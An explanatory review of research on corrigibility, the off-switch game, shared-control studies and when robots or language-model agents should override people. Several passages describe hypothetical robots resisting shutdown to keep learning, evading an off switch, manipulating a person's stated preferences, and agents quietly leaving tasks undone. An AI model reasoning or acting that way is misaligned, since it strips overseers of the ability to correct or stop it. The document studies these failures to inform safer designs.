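A shutdown-aligned robot need not be obedient, so Carey and Everitt also prove when it will follow every shutdown order the human gives. The robot must not shut down all the time, its decision must again determine whether it shuts down, and shutting down must do no harm on average. If there is any chance that the human will order a shutdown, or fail to order one she needs, the robot must also never be able to rule out that shutting down is better.

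This last requirement conflicts with the first four conditions. A robot that knows her preferences and everything else behind her request can work out whether shutting down is better given what she knows, so no uncertainty remains. Both sets of conditions can hold only if she never orders a shutdown and never needs one.

Carey and Everitt also give an example in which a shutdown-aligned robot leaves the human without real control. A person has one of three preferences, and the robot can manipulate her into reporting the next one on the list instead of her own. A robot that knows about the shift can decode her report and expects to earn more than 2/3 of a point. If the manipulation doesn't affect her the way the robot believes, the expected result is −2/3. A robot that leaves her alone and does what she reports earns 2/3 in both cases.

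## What do studies with people and with current AI systems show?

The theorems describe what a robot should do if people give orders in a certain way, but they don't establish whether real people do. Milli and colleagues' model also assumes that a person keeps giving orders in the same way after the robot overrides her, and it measures only how good the result is for her. The model therefore leaves out people who mind losing control, or who get careless because the robot will correct them.

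Most of the relevant experiments with people concern shared control, in which a robot combines a person's commands with its guess at her goal. For example, she might steer a robot arm with a joystick while the robot works out which object she is reaching for. These experiments show how people perform and feel when a robot partly overrides them. They can't show whether a robot becomes less obedient over months as it learns someone's lasting preferences, because the robot infers each goal within seconds and the goal changes with the next task.

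### Timid and aggressive help

Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, describe many kinds of shared control with one formula:

$$\text{next position}=(1-w)\,U+w\,P$$

Here $U$ is the position the person commands, $P$ is the position the robot predicts she wants, and $w$ is the robot's share of control. The robot obeys her if $w$ is 0 and ignores her if $w$ is 1. For values in between, it partly obeys, so this setup is a poor fit for Milli and colleagues' definition of obedience, under which a robot either carries out an order or doesn't.

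Eight students used their body movements to steer a robot arm and pick up the farther of two objects on a table. In half of the tasks, the researchers told the robot which object this was. In the other half, the robot assumed that the student wanted whichever object was nearer, so it was wrong until the student had moved close enough to the right one.

The robot helped in either a timid or an aggressive mode. In the timid mode, $w$ rose with the robot's confidence but never reached 1. In the aggressive mode, the robot took over as soon as its confidence passed a threshold. Its confidence depended only on how close the robot was to the object it had predicted, so it could be very confident in a wrong prediction.

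A task took about 28 seconds on average. Aggressive help took 19.4 seconds longer than timid help overall, but the robot was wrong half the time by design. Dragan and Srinivasa estimate that aggressive help is faster if the robot is wrong in less than 16% of cases. These figures imply that aggressive help saved roughly 9 seconds when the robot was right and lost roughly 48 when it was wrong. The robot therefore had to be right more than five times as often as it was wrong for taking over to save time overall.

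The students mostly preferred the faster mode. On hard tasks where the robot had identified the right object, every student was faster with aggressive help, and some strongly preferred it even when it saved them little time. On easy tasks where the robot was right, opinions were split, and some students chose timid help even though it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control.

The robot's behavior also changed how the students gave commands. They moved less precisely when the robot was aggressive, which made their goals harder to predict. A robot that overrides people may therefore make their orders less informative, contrary to Milli and colleagues' assumption. But when the robot headed for the wrong object, the students quickly pushed the other way, which lowered its confidence and made it follow them again.

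Some students followed the aggressive robot's motion without realising that they weren't in control. A person who doesn't know about an override can't object to it. The two-armed system in *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026) addresses this with handles that give the operator a tactile cue when the robot intervenes. That study assigned 30 people to manual control, assistance based on the geometry of the task, or assistance that also accounted for their emotional state.

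In *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, a later version of their work, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) conclude that the robot's share of control should depend on its confidence in itself and in the user. These correspond to the variance and the noise level in the off-switch game. They add that the robot's share should depend on the particular user, since people differ in how they like to be helped.

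### Faster, but not better liked

The blending robot helps only with the most probable goal. The robot in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) instead weights every possible goal by its probability, much as the posterior-mean robot weights every possible set of preferences. If all the objects on a table lie ahead of the arm, the robot can start moving forward before it knows which one the person wants. To keep the calculation manageable, it plans as though it will learn the true goal at the next step, so it never acts just to find out what she wants.

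Ten people with experience in robotics used both systems to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup with two joysticks. They were significantly faster with the new robot ($p=0.006$) and gave it significantly less input ($p=0.021$). The researchers expected them to prefer the new robot, but their average rating was 2.9 on a scale from 1 (preferring the blending robot) to 7 (preferring the new robot). This slight preference for the blending robot wasn't statistically significant, and the sample was small.

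The participants recognised that they could work faster with the new robot, but they felt less in control. They rated the two systems more similarly on whether the robot had done what they wanted. Some people may therefore dislike losing control even when the robot's action matches their wishes. One participant got faster with practice but still disliked "feeling it has a mind of it's own".

In Milli and colleagues' terms, the robot's features leave out this reward. The robot counts the seconds saved but not the annoyance, so it overestimates its autonomy advantage. If a designer added a feature for the person being in control, the robot would override them less often.

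People also used the systems differently. Some who preferred the new robot let it do most of the work and gave only enough input to steer it to the right object. Those who preferred blending often ended up working against the new robot. Its design relied on the assumption that people would ignore its help when they gave commands, and Javdani and colleagues proposed modeling the interaction as a game between person and robot to avoid this assumption. Some participants thought they might come to like the new robot with more practice, but the study recorded three grasps per system, too few to test this.

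### Obeying unless the order is bad enough

A robot can also obey orders that it considers slightly worse than the best action, and override only the worst ones. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a copilot that follows such a rule. It first estimates the value of every action and subtracts the value of the worst, which gives a score $Q'$. It then discards every action that fails the test

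$$Q'(a)\ge(1-\alpha)\,Q'(a^*)$$

where $a^*$ is the action it rates highest and $\alpha$ is its tolerance for imperfect commands. From those that remain, it takes the action most similar to the pilot's command.

Suppose four actions have scores of 10, 8, 5 and 0, and $\alpha$ is 0.6. The copilot then takes only actions that score at least 4. If the pilot orders the action worth 5, the copilot obeys, although another action scores twice as high. If she orders the action worth 0, the copilot picks whichever of the other three is most similar to it. The optimal robot in Milli and colleagues' model would always choose the action worth 10. Reddy and colleagues give the pilot more control because people steer by watching the effects of their own commands, so a copilot that constantly ignores those commands makes them worse.

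Twelve people each played Lunar Lander 30 times alone and 30 times with the copilot. They could see the landing site, while the copilot had to infer it from their commands. Every participant landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less often with the copilot's help. The pairs also succeeded more often than the copilot did alone, but they crashed more often. Participants found the copilot especially useful for avoiding crashes, but somewhat inconsistent, and they thought it focused too much on steadying the craft and too little on slowing its descent. The researchers collected these opinions informally and didn't compare the copilot with a more obedient one.

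Four people then flew a real quadrotor, which had to land on a pad with its camera pointing at a chosen object. The copilot knew where the pad was but not which object the pilot had to film. Here too the pairs did better than pilots alone, but this result is not evidence for overriding, because $\alpha$ was 1 whenever the pilot pressed a key, so the copilot carried out her command exactly. It flew by its own judgement only when she pressed nothing. The pilots typically turned the camera towards the object and then let the copilot land.

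This copilot also received a reward after each attempt that depended on whether the landing had succeeded, so it could correct mistakes in how it interpreted the pilot's commands. The robot in Milli and colleagues' model can't do this because it receives only orders.

### Later studies of shared control

*Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy* (2020) tested another copilot on Lunar Lander and on a task in which people flew to a floating target. The copilot wasn't given any information about which task the pilot was doing. Participants compared it with a placebo without knowing which was which, and all of them rated the real copilot more favourably in Lunar Lander. *Reinforcement Learning for Shared Autonomy Drone Landings* (2022) reports that the earlier method of Reddy and colleagues couldn't be trained on several randomly generated environments and did poorly with a different simulated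 pilot.

These copilots can still go wrong if the person wants something outside their experience. In *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021) built a robot that checks whether any goal on its list would explain the person's input. If none does, it returns control to her, learns the new goal by watching her do the task, and adds it to the list. In a user study, the robot outperformed earlier methods when the goal was missing from its list and still performed well when the goal was there. This supports treating input that no listed goal explains well as a reason to obey, at least for tasks that a person can complete without help.

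Recent studies with people suggest that sharing control doesn't always help, and that people value control for more than its effect on the result. *Sharing but Not Caring* (2025) compared two ways of steering a telepresence robot, which lets someone look around a distant place. In one, the person and the robot steered together. In the other, the person switched between driving and letting the robot drive. The two methods didn't differ significantly in efficiency or effort. People who preferred switching often said it gave them more control and was less complicated. A questionnaire on how much control people feel they have over their lives didn't predict which method they preferred.

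*Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025) surveyed 21 people aged 18 to 34 about household robots. Involving a third party, such as a remote operator, reduced their sense of agency more than having the robot act autonomously did. They also cared more about keeping it when a task seemed riskier. This could put them in conflict with a robot that considers them unreliable, because higher stakes also increase the expected loss from obeying a mistaken order, which gives the robot more reason to override them. But the participants were mostly women recruited at one university, with little experience of robots, and their survey answers may not match how they would react to a real robot.

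### A test of goal inference on a larger scale

In shared-control studies, the robot usually chooses among a few goals. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a Minecraft assistant that has to infer the plan of a whole house while a person builds it. The assistant needed a simulated person to practise with during training, so they first recorded five people building houses and compared their actions with those of eight simulated builders.

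This directly tests how well some standard assumptions describe people. One simulated builder learned to maximise its reward with some random variation, to approximate the noisily rational human. After five minutes it had finished 96% of the house on average, whereas real people had finished 42%. It was also the worst of the eight at predicting what people would do next. Builders that only imitated the recordings predicted actions far better but worked too slowly. Those that combined imitation with planning did well on both measures, and the one Laidlaw and colleagues chose had finished 44% after five minutes.

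The first builder's failure doesn't rule out the noisily rational model in general. That builder had only one amount of randomness, and placing hundreds of blocks with a keyboard and mouse is harder than ordering a brisk or a gentle ride. But the choice of builder affected how well the assistant performed. When Laidlaw and colleagues paired each trained assistant with all eight simulated builders, the assistants that had practised with the two reward-maximising builders did worst.

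They compared their assistant with two systems modelled on common ways of training AI. One learned from 10,000 simulated building sessions to predict what the person would do, and acted only when it was confident, like a program that autocompletes code. The other started from the same model and then learned to imitate an expert human assistant. A simulated builder needed roughly 245 block actions when working alone. These two systems saved the builder only four or five of them, while the new assistant saved about 66 and built 26% of the house itself.

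Sixteen people then took part in an experiment. Each person built the same house once for practice and then four more times in random order: alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with the new assistant, and with a human expert. They didn't know which assistant they had.

| Assistant | Average helpfulness rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Trained by imitation | 1.7 |
| Trained to infer the goal | 3.1 |
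| Human expert | 4.0 |

Participants also had to place or break significantly fewer blocks with the new assistant than when building alone. They liked how it learned from corrections.

These results show that an assistant that is uncertain about the goal can help real people in a task with an enormous number of possible goals. They provide less evidence about overriding orders, because the assistant never refused one. Each participant also knew exactly what she wanted, since she could see her house as a transparent blueprint, and she could undo a wrong block by breaking it.

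Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in the same way. The messages would be the moves in the game, and the hidden goal would be a description of what the user wants. They argue that the usual training, which rewards single responses that people rate highly, discourages a model from asking questions. A model trained over a whole conversation would have a reason to ask, because the user's answer could help it later. They haven't yet tested this.

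### Do language-model agents ask?

A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks, for instance by running commands or searching the web. People often give such agents incomplete instructions. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts research agents' responses into three groups: asking for the missing detail, stating an assumption and carrying on, and carrying on as if nothing were missing. The second response resembles what Teitelman's DWIM did when it was moderately certain, except that DWIM gave the user time to object before going ahead.

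*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (July 2026) tested agents on incomplete instructions for managing computer systems. The target could be unclear, as when someone asks the agent to delete "the failed checkpoint" and several have failed, or the intent could be vague. The paper also varied how much of the system a mistake could affect.

How often an agent asked depended mostly on the model. Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, asked in 38.3% of runs with one set of supporting software and 44.5% with another. DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7% and went ahead in 83%. The agents almost never refused outright. When they stopped, they either asked a question or left the task undone without saying so.

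The coding agents asked for clarification more often as the target of an instruction became less clear, but not as the intent became vaguer or the potential damage from a mistake increased. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* attributes this to whether the agent has a specific question to ask. If there are three failed checkpoints, the agent can ask which one the user means. When the intent is vague, it has no such specific question, and a dangerous instruction may not be missing any details.

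Unlike these agents, a robot in the off-switch game with a fixed penalty for each question would ask more when the stakes are higher. It also wouldn't need a missing detail to ask about, because it only asks for permission, which an agent could do before any dangerous command. These agents don't seem to have decided to ask by calculating how useful the answer would be.

Other tests also find that agents ask too little. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark on which ten language models asked too few questions, a problem that got worse as conversations went on. On another, agents tended to make up missing details of a command instead of asking for them. *AgentAbstain* itself pairs each case in which the agent shouldn't act with a similar one in which it should. Without the cases that call for action, an agent could get a perfect score by never doing anything unprompted.

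In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that language models often settle on one interpretation of an ambiguous question and give a confident wrong answer. Changing only the instructions made the models either ask for clarification of every question or ask clarifying questions too vague to be useful.

Li and colleagues therefore train models with two rewards. The first measures how much more probable the correct answer becomes after the user replies, which encourages useful questions. The second depends on whether the original question was labelled as ambiguous, which teaches the model when to ask. Both need training data in which someone has already recorded the correct answer or whether the question is ambiguous. Such labels are feasible for factual questions, but harder to get for what a particular person wants.

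*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) also scores a question by how much it reduces the agent's uncertainty about the user's goal. It notes that an agent with tools can make irreversible mistakes if it acts too soon. But the question that reduces uncertainty the most isn't always the most valuable. If Rob has no idea which floor Alice would like, asking about the floor could teach him more than asking whether she wants the hotel at all, but only the second question could save her from paying for a hotel she doesn't want.

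An agent could instead ask the user a question whenever it says that it is unsure. But it may be unsure because it doesn't know what the user wants or because the task is too hard for it, and asking helps mainly in the first case. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) separates these two causes. The agent gives several uncertainty scores between 0 and 1 at every step, and each task has one label for whether the agent succeeded and another for whether the instruction was incomplete. A score that predicts failure very well could still be a poor guide to when the agent should ask.

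None of these experiments shows a language model overriding someone because it has inferred what she prefers. An agent that makes up a missing detail has gone beyond its instructions, but it may only be guessing. To detect the mechanism in Milli and colleagues' model, researchers would have to give an agent the same order many times while varying the information it has about the user. An agent with this mechanism should override her more often when it has more evidence that she wants something else, and less often when it has evidence that she rarely makes mistakes.

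### Guide dogs and intelligent disobedience

A guide dog learns to refuse when its handler tells it to walk into danger. Trainers call this intelligent disobedience. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, argues that AI systems should be able to do the same, and describes five steps for deciding when:

1. Keep to standing goals, such as the handler's safety.
2. Work out what the handler wants at the moment.
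3. Infer how she plans to get it.
4. Check whether her plan fits both her current aim and the standing goals.
5. If it doesn't, suggest something else, ask, or override her.

The second and third steps involve inferring preferences, but the dog's refusal at the kerb depends very little on those steps. The dog only has to assume that its handler doesn't want to be hit by a car. It refuses because it can see the car and she can't, so the case is closer to Garber and colleagues' file-deletion game than to a robot that has learned someone's tastes from her orders. The handler needn't be irrational, since her order would have been sensible if the road had been clear.

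Mirsky also sets out six levels of autonomy and what disobedience would mean at each. A system with no autonomy can't disobey on purpose. At the first level, a system supports a person's own actions and the person is supposed to have the final say, yet Mirsky's example of disobedience is a grammar checker that corrects a legal document after the user has dismissed the correction. The guide dog's refusal belongs to the second level. Pulling the handler around an obstacle belongs to the third, because the dog briefly takes control. At the fourth level, a robot breaks the limits on where or how it may operate, as when a warehouse robot leaves its fenced area to carry explosives away from a fire. At the highest level, a robot rejects its mission altogether.

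At the top two levels, the system therefore disobeys constraints or a mission that someone set in advance, rather than an order from the user. Mirsky considers this uncommon in current systems. Vehicles that can overrule their operators already exist under water, on land and in the air, where the goals and rules are fairly clear and the sensors reliable. Surgery, teaching and mental health care are harder, because the system would have to understand complicated human aims and might wait a long time to find out whether it had been right.

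Mirsky's paper presents an argument, not a new experiment. Mirsky recommends starting with cases in which human and machine fully share their goals, in controlled settings, with designers keeping ultimate control. The first condition excludes robots that are wrong about the person's goals. Mirsky does warn that people could exploit a system's ability to disobey to get around its safeguards, and that a refusal that seems wrong to the user could damage her trust even if it turns out well. In one experiment Mirsky cites, operators trusted a system more and performed better when they could ask for explanations as needed instead of receiving a fixed series.

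*The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (2026) formally models guide-dog behavior as a game between a leader, who gives instructions, and a follower, who knows more about the dangers. The follower's best strategy prevents harm and gets the pair to the goal whenever a safe path exists. Researchers can also use the game to train robots to disobey. The game assumes that the dangers don't move, which the paper's conclusion notes is unrealistic for a guide dog in traffic.

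Robots can refuse requests for many reasons unrelated to a person's preferences. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) includes the examples of a robot that can't make a sandwich because it has no ingredients and a cleaning robot that leaves a spill because another robot is due to clean that floor. A robot that won't bring a beer to someone with alcoholism comes closer to the disobedience in Milli and colleagues' model if it refuses because it has inferred that he would rather stay sober. But it could also refuse because of a fixed rule about alcohol, without inferring anything about him, and an observer who saw only the refusal couldn't tell which was the reason.

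The same paper assumes that the person who gave the order should be able to make the robot comply despite its objection. With a guide dog, this could be dangerous because the handler still can't see the car when she repeats the order. But she now knows from the refusal that something may be wrong, so if she insists after thinking about that, her second order is better informed than her first.

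## Should a designer let the robot decide when to stop obeying?

A designer can let a robot use its own estimate to decide whether to obey when a person insists on an order the robot considers a mistake. The robot then obeys less as it becomes more confident. Alternatively, the designer can build in some form of obedience that remains no matter how confident the robot becomes.

### The case for letting the robot judge

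Milli and colleagues want robots to judge orders for themselves in the long run, because a robot that always obeys can never do better than the person giving the orders. But they consider it almost certain that a robot's model of human preferences will be wrong, and they warn that the benefit of autonomy can then turn into a loss, which they call "the rebellion regret". Until models improve, they want designers to err on the side of obedience, for example by adding extra features to the robot's preference model or having the robot obey for a trial period.

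Russell (2019) argues in *Human Compatible* that if a sufficiently intelligent machine has an incentive to bring something about, people will generally be unable to write a prohibition that stops it. The logician Moshe Vardi had suggested telling a robot to fetch the coffee without disabling its off switch. Russell replies that the robot could keep to the letter of this rule by surrounding the switch with a moat full of piranhas. He compares such rules to tax law, which governments have failed to free of loopholes for thousands of years. In his view, the best protection against a misbehaving robot is to have one that wants to defer, just as the best protection against tax avoidance is a taxpayer who wants to pay.

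In Russell's proposal, the robot's uncertainty about what people want gives it a reason to defer to them. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he calls this uncertainty crucial to building provably beneficial AI systems of any level of intelligence.

### The problem of fully updated deference

*Problem of fully updated deference*, an essay from Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation MIRI, objects that uncertainty gives a robot a reason to defer only while it has something to learn from people, and that it may be able to learn without deferring.

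Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a robot that has three equally likely theories of what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When the robot starts making blue paperclips, its programmer shouts and lunges for the off switch, which is strong evidence that people don't want them. If the robot then picks one of the other two theories, it has a 50% chance of being right. If it splits production evenly between the two remaining products, it is certain to achieve half the possible value.

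Suppose people left to themselves would achieve 80% of whatever they want. The robot then estimates that letting them switch it off is worth 0.8, while guessing between two equally likely theories of what they want is worth 0.5. The case for deferring gets stronger with more theories, since a guess among a hundred equally likely ones is worth only 0.01.

But the robot could also refuse to be switched off, ask what people want, and then produce it. It estimates that this plan is worth 1, minus whatever it loses while learning. Deferring is better only if the robot would lose more than 0.2 while learning. Even before it learns anything, the robot has a reason to keep people from using the switch if it can predict that it will later find out what they want.

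The off-switch theorem doesn't rule this out, because switching off in that game means giving up only a single action. A human who never errs already chooses correctly between that action and doing nothing, so the robot can't do better than asking her, whatever else it knows. In the paperclip example, switching off also means giving up everything the robot could do for people afterwards. For the same reason, Freedman and Gleave's robot ignored a shutdown order when it had 99 rounds left.

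If one of the robot's theories is correct, people get 1 instead of 0.8 when it resists. If they want neither paperclips nor staples, they get nothing instead of 0.8. The robot does the same calculation in both cases, so it resists in both.

The MIRI essay considers two ways to rescue the proposal. A designer could make the robot believe it can't learn what people want by watching them. But the robot defers only because it expects people to act on what they want, and if they do, it can learn from their actions. The designer could instead give the robot uncertainty that no observation could resolve. The robot would then average over the remaining possibilities and treat the average as a fixed goal, so it would have no more reason to defer than a robot with no uncertainty.

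The essay suggests that the robot would need to believe that its own reasoning will turn out wrong, even after it has allowed for this belief. It compares this to Death in Damascus, a puzzle in which Death, an excellent predictor, tells a man that he will die in whichever of two cities he chooses. The essay offers the comparison only as a direction for research.

### An off switch is for robots with faults

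Carey's argument starts from software bugs rather than future learning. An off switch is useful mainly when every other safeguard has failed, but a robot that defers because it is uncertain will do so only if most of its other parts work. Carey's games with a sign error showed that a robot with the wrong reward formula can be certain that it should ignore a shutdown order.

To prevent this through uncertainty alone, designers would have to make the robot uncertain about everything that could matter. Exact reasoning over so many possibilities is intractable, so they would need approximations that are free of bugs and let the robot learn whatever turned out to matter in every future situation where its values might be wrong. Carey considers this too much to ask of an emergency measure.

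The 2015 report by Soares and others sets a different standard. In Carey's restatement, a corrigible system should:

- have an incentive to shut down when someone presses the button
- have no incentive to prevent people from pressing it
- have no incentive to press it itself
- have an incentive to create other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.

These requirements don't depend on whether the system thinks the person is right, so a child who pressed the button by accident would also stop it. This is the main outcome that Milli and colleagues' robot is meant to avoid.

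### Russell's two answers

Russell asks in *Human Compatible* whether a robot will eventually stop deferring as it learns, and answers "yes and yes". The first yes refers to a harmless case. If the robot's prior gives any nonzero probability to what the person really wants, the robot will eventually become certain of it. The person then has no reason to mind that it stops deferring, because it does exactly what she would have done in its place.

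If a robot's prior rules out the human's true preferences, the robot usually becomes certain of whichever remaining possibility is closest to them. In Russell's example, Harriet values paperclips at 12 cents, but her robot, Robbie, is sure that the value lies between 25 and 75 cents, so it ends up certain that the value is 25. Russell acknowledges that such a robot resembles the old kind with a fixed objective and won't let Harriet switch it off. His solution is never to rule out any logically possible preference.

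A false belief of this kind is sometimes harmless. In Russell's paperclip game, Robbie can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each, and the values of a paperclip and a staple add up to $1. If a paperclip is worth 12 cents to Harriet, the best choice is 90 staples, which are worth $79.20 to her. Robbie is certain that a paperclip is worth 25 cents, but still makes 90 staples.

Russell also imagines that Harriet values paperclips at 12 cents on weekdays and 80 cents at weekends. No single number describes this, so Robbie has the same problem as the car with no feature for tolls. If he settles on the weekly average of about 31 cents, he makes staples every day, even at weekends, when paperclips are worth four times as much to her as staples.

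The hardest case is a preference that nobody thought to list. Suppose Robbie's list of climate concerns covers sea level, rainfall and much else, but not the colour of the sky. If turning the sky orange would slightly improve the things on his list, he will do it. Russell wants robots to allow for an unlimited number of unknown attributes, and to treat any choice they can't explain as a possible sign of one. In 2019 he knew of no working example. The robots that Merker, Ngui and their colleagues have built since then still need either a complete list of features or a person who notices that a feature is missing.

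Even in the benign case, the argument for letting the robot decide depends on more than a broad prior. The robot also needs a correct model of Harriet's mistakes, since it can't tell her preferences from her errors by her behaviour alone. It has to update its beliefs properly, and Neth notes that even approximating Bayesian updating is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. Harriet's preferences also have to stay the same while the robot learns. Neth worries that a robot might have an incentive to change them to ones that are easier to satisfy, and this problem would remain even if the robot always let her switch it off.

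A robot that knows its user's preferences perfectly could still need an off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the robot may lack a key fact that the user has, and so choose something she knows to be disastrous. For example, it could book a hotel that suits her taste but that she has just heard burned down.

The larger problem is that nobody can tell from a robot's confidence whether it has inferred a person's preferences correctly. A robot that is wrong about them can be as certain as one that is right and, as in the case of the carsick passenger, just as obedient.

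### What Russell and Yudkowsky say to each other

Astral Codex Ten also published a short exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky. Russell objects that the paperclip robot is certain of a terrible goal, which could happen only if its designer had given zero probability to everything except paperclips of various colours. Yudkowsky replies that a robot stops learning before it is certain, when it no longer expects new evidence to be worth gathering, and then acts on the average of its remaining theories. He expects that average to be far from human values for any learning rule that people know how to write down.

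Russell also argues that a small error would do little harm. If the robot's final goal still gives people 99.9% of what the right goal would have given them, they are probably much better off than they would be on their own. A small error does little harm by definition if we measure the error by what people lose. But a robot whose list of concerns is 99.9% complete may not achieve such a result, and Russell's own example of the orange sky shows how one missing item could matter.

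Russell points out that refusing to be switched off in order to "keep observing" is itself an action. Under the off-switch argument, the robot should ask permission first unless it is certain that observing is harmless. But a robot in the off-switch game defers only if the human's answer could change its decision. Under both of the paperclip robot's remaining theories, learning and then acting is better than switching off, so the programmer can't change its decision by reaching for the switch. Russell's reply works if the robot has at least one theory under which its continued existence does harm, and that theory is likely enough.

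Astral Codex Ten concludes that the two mainly disagree about whether a robot could end up with a model of human preferences that is wrong and can't be corrected. Yudkowsky accepts that a good enough learning rule would produce a robot nobody needs to stop. But he argues that if its designers got one line of that rule wrong, the robot wouldn't let them fix it.

### What it costs to exaggerate the robot's uncertainty

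A designer who fears overconfidence might make the robot less certain than its evidence justifies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated how this affects the robot's usefulness. In their model, a designer programs a robot for a customer she has never met. She knows from market research how much customers vary, and the robot will receive a noisy estimate of what this customer wants. The designer can make the robot more uncertain by programming it to treat the estimate as noisier than it is.

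They found that the robot is most valuable to the customer when its uncertainty matches the true posterior's. Extra uncertainty gives it a stronger incentive to defer but makes it less useful. The earlier example of the robot that took readings shows why value falls when uncertainty is either too high or too low. When the estimated value is 1 and the noise level is 0.6, the robot defers if it believes the variance is above 1.2. If the true variance is 1 and the designer inflates it to 1.5, the robot defers when it shouldn't, and the customer loses 0.03 points on average. If the true variance is 1.33 and the robot believes it is 1, the robot acts alone when it should have deferred, and she loses 0.02.

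Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also found that the loss from strengthening the incentive grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from. An extreme case is a robot that treats the customer's estimates as pure noise. Suppose the value of each option is a standard Gaussian, and the customer's estimate of it has an error of the same variance. The robot may propose one option, which the customer accepts exactly when it is worth more than zero.

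| Number of options | Value if the robot uses the estimates | Value if it ignores them | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 1.12 | 0.40 | 0.72 |

The customer can reject a bad proposal but can't replace it with a good one. If there is only one option, only her veto matters. If there are ten, the robot is useful mainly for finding the best one, and a robot that ignores her estimates has to propose one at random.

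The robot that ignores the estimates always expects to gain 0.40 points by deferring. The robot that uses them expects to gain about 0.12 on average with one option, but only 0.03 with ten, because the best of ten usually looks good enough to choose without asking. So the more options a robot has, the more useful information the designer has to discard to keep the incentive to defer strong. A milder exaggeration wouldn't change which option looks best in this example, so it would do harm only if the customer made mistakes.

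This calculation assumes that the designer's model is right. If the model may be wrong, the true uncertainty is larger than the robot calculates, and making the robot more uncertain could make it both safer and more useful. But this helps only if the possibilities the robot then considers include the truth, which they wouldn't for Carey's faulty robot.

### Obedience that doesn't depend on doubt

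The most direct alternative is to hard-code the response to a shutdown order. Carey would like a small, simple module that detects the order and overrides everything else, ideally with code engineers can rigorously verify. It should work even if the prior, the reward formula or the list of actions is wrong. But the rest of the robot must have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and some small incentive to keep it.

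These last conditions are needed because a robot can avoid situations in which anyone could give the order, as one did in Carey's games. Russell's piranha moat illustrates the same problem. Carey and Russell agree that a rule is not enough if the robot has a motive to get around it. They disagree about whether that motive should disappear because the robot is uncertain, or for a reason that would still hold if the robot's beliefs were wrong. Carey thinks a design of the second kind is feasible but doesn't provide one.

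Nayebi's design gives the robot five separate objectives, ranked in this order: deferring to people, keeping the off switch accessible, telling the truth, limiting side effects, and doing the task. The task reward is capped, and the objectives' weights are so far apart that the robot can't make up for violating a higher objective by doing better on lower ones. Suppose a faulty robot expects 54 points from continuing after a shutdown order. Those points would outweigh the order in an ordinary design, but in Nayebi's they count only towards the lowest objective, so the robot stops.

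Nayebi proves that this works for a single decision in a version of the off-switch game where the human and the robot have different information. For longer tasks, he proves a limit on the probability of a violation if the robot has learned each objective with only a small error. The design therefore replaces the problem of learning what people want with that of learning what counts as deferring to them. The second problem is probably easier, but a large error in solving it would affect the objective that outranks all the others. Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can decide whether a system modified by an attacker will ever violate these conditions.

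Hudson's corrigibility transformation modifies an existing goal by changing how the robot scores its actions. For each action, the robot predicts the reward it would get if it could prevent any shutdown or change to its goal without losing any reward. It then receives that predicted reward even when it accepts the shutdown or change. Suppose a robot can fetch coffee by a short route past its off switch or by a long detour around it. An ordinary robot might take the detour so that nobody stops it. The transformed robot scores both routes as though nobody could stop it, so it takes the short one.

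Hudson demonstrated the method in two simple grid environments. It removes the robot's motive for avoiding correction, but it doesn't make the robot seek correction. If the route that avoids the switch were shorter, the robot would take it. The robot also plans as though no shutdown will happen, so it has little reason to prepare for one, for instance by putting hot coffee where no one will knock it over.

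Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon argue for incomplete preferences, where the robot can neither prefer one of two outcomes nor consider them equally good. A small benefit then needn't decide what the robot does, whereas the slightest benefit did in Carey's games because the robot was exactly indifferent. Similarly, someone who can't decide between becoming a doctor and becoming a musician usually still can't decide if being a doctor pays $10 more.

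The robot still needs a rule for what to do when it has no preference. Benavoli and colleagues also want some values to be non-Archimedean, meaning that no amount of a lesser good can outweigh them. This resembles Nayebi's ranking. Like Russell, they consider uncertainty necessary, so their proposal adds to his approach instead of replacing it.

### Refusing a task and resisting a stop

Milli and colleagues' measure of obedience counts every disobeyed order equally, but a designer can treat orders differently. If a robot car refuses to drive faster, its passenger can still insist, complain or take a taxi, but if it refuses to stop, she loses her means of correcting all its other mistakes. So a designer could let the robot use its estimate of what a person wants to decide whether to follow ordinary orders, and still require it to stop whenever an authorised person says so.

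Such a robot keeps most of its autonomy advantage and gives up only the gains from ignoring mistaken orders to stop. Let $q$ be the probability that the robot's model is dangerously wrong, $L$ the loss if nobody can stop it in that case, and $m$ the average loss from mistaken stops when the model is right. If people always stop a faulty robot in time, obeying every stop order is better when

$$qL>(1-q)\,m$$

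Suppose a faulty robot would cause a loss of 50 points, and people stop a working robot by mistake 1% of the time, which loses 10 points each time. Then $m$ is 0.1, and the rule is worthwhile if the chance of a dangerous fault is above about 0.2%. The robot can't supply this probability, because a robot with a fault it doesn't know about will estimate that $q$ is close to zero. The designer has to get it from elsewhere, such as the record of similar systems.

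The rule is less attractive when stopping is dangerous, as in Russell's version of the toddler example, where the car is on a freeway. The designer could limit who may give the order, or define stopping as pulling over safely. Either change would prevent the accident without letting the car judge whether an adult has a good enough reason to stop it.

### What AI developers ask of their models

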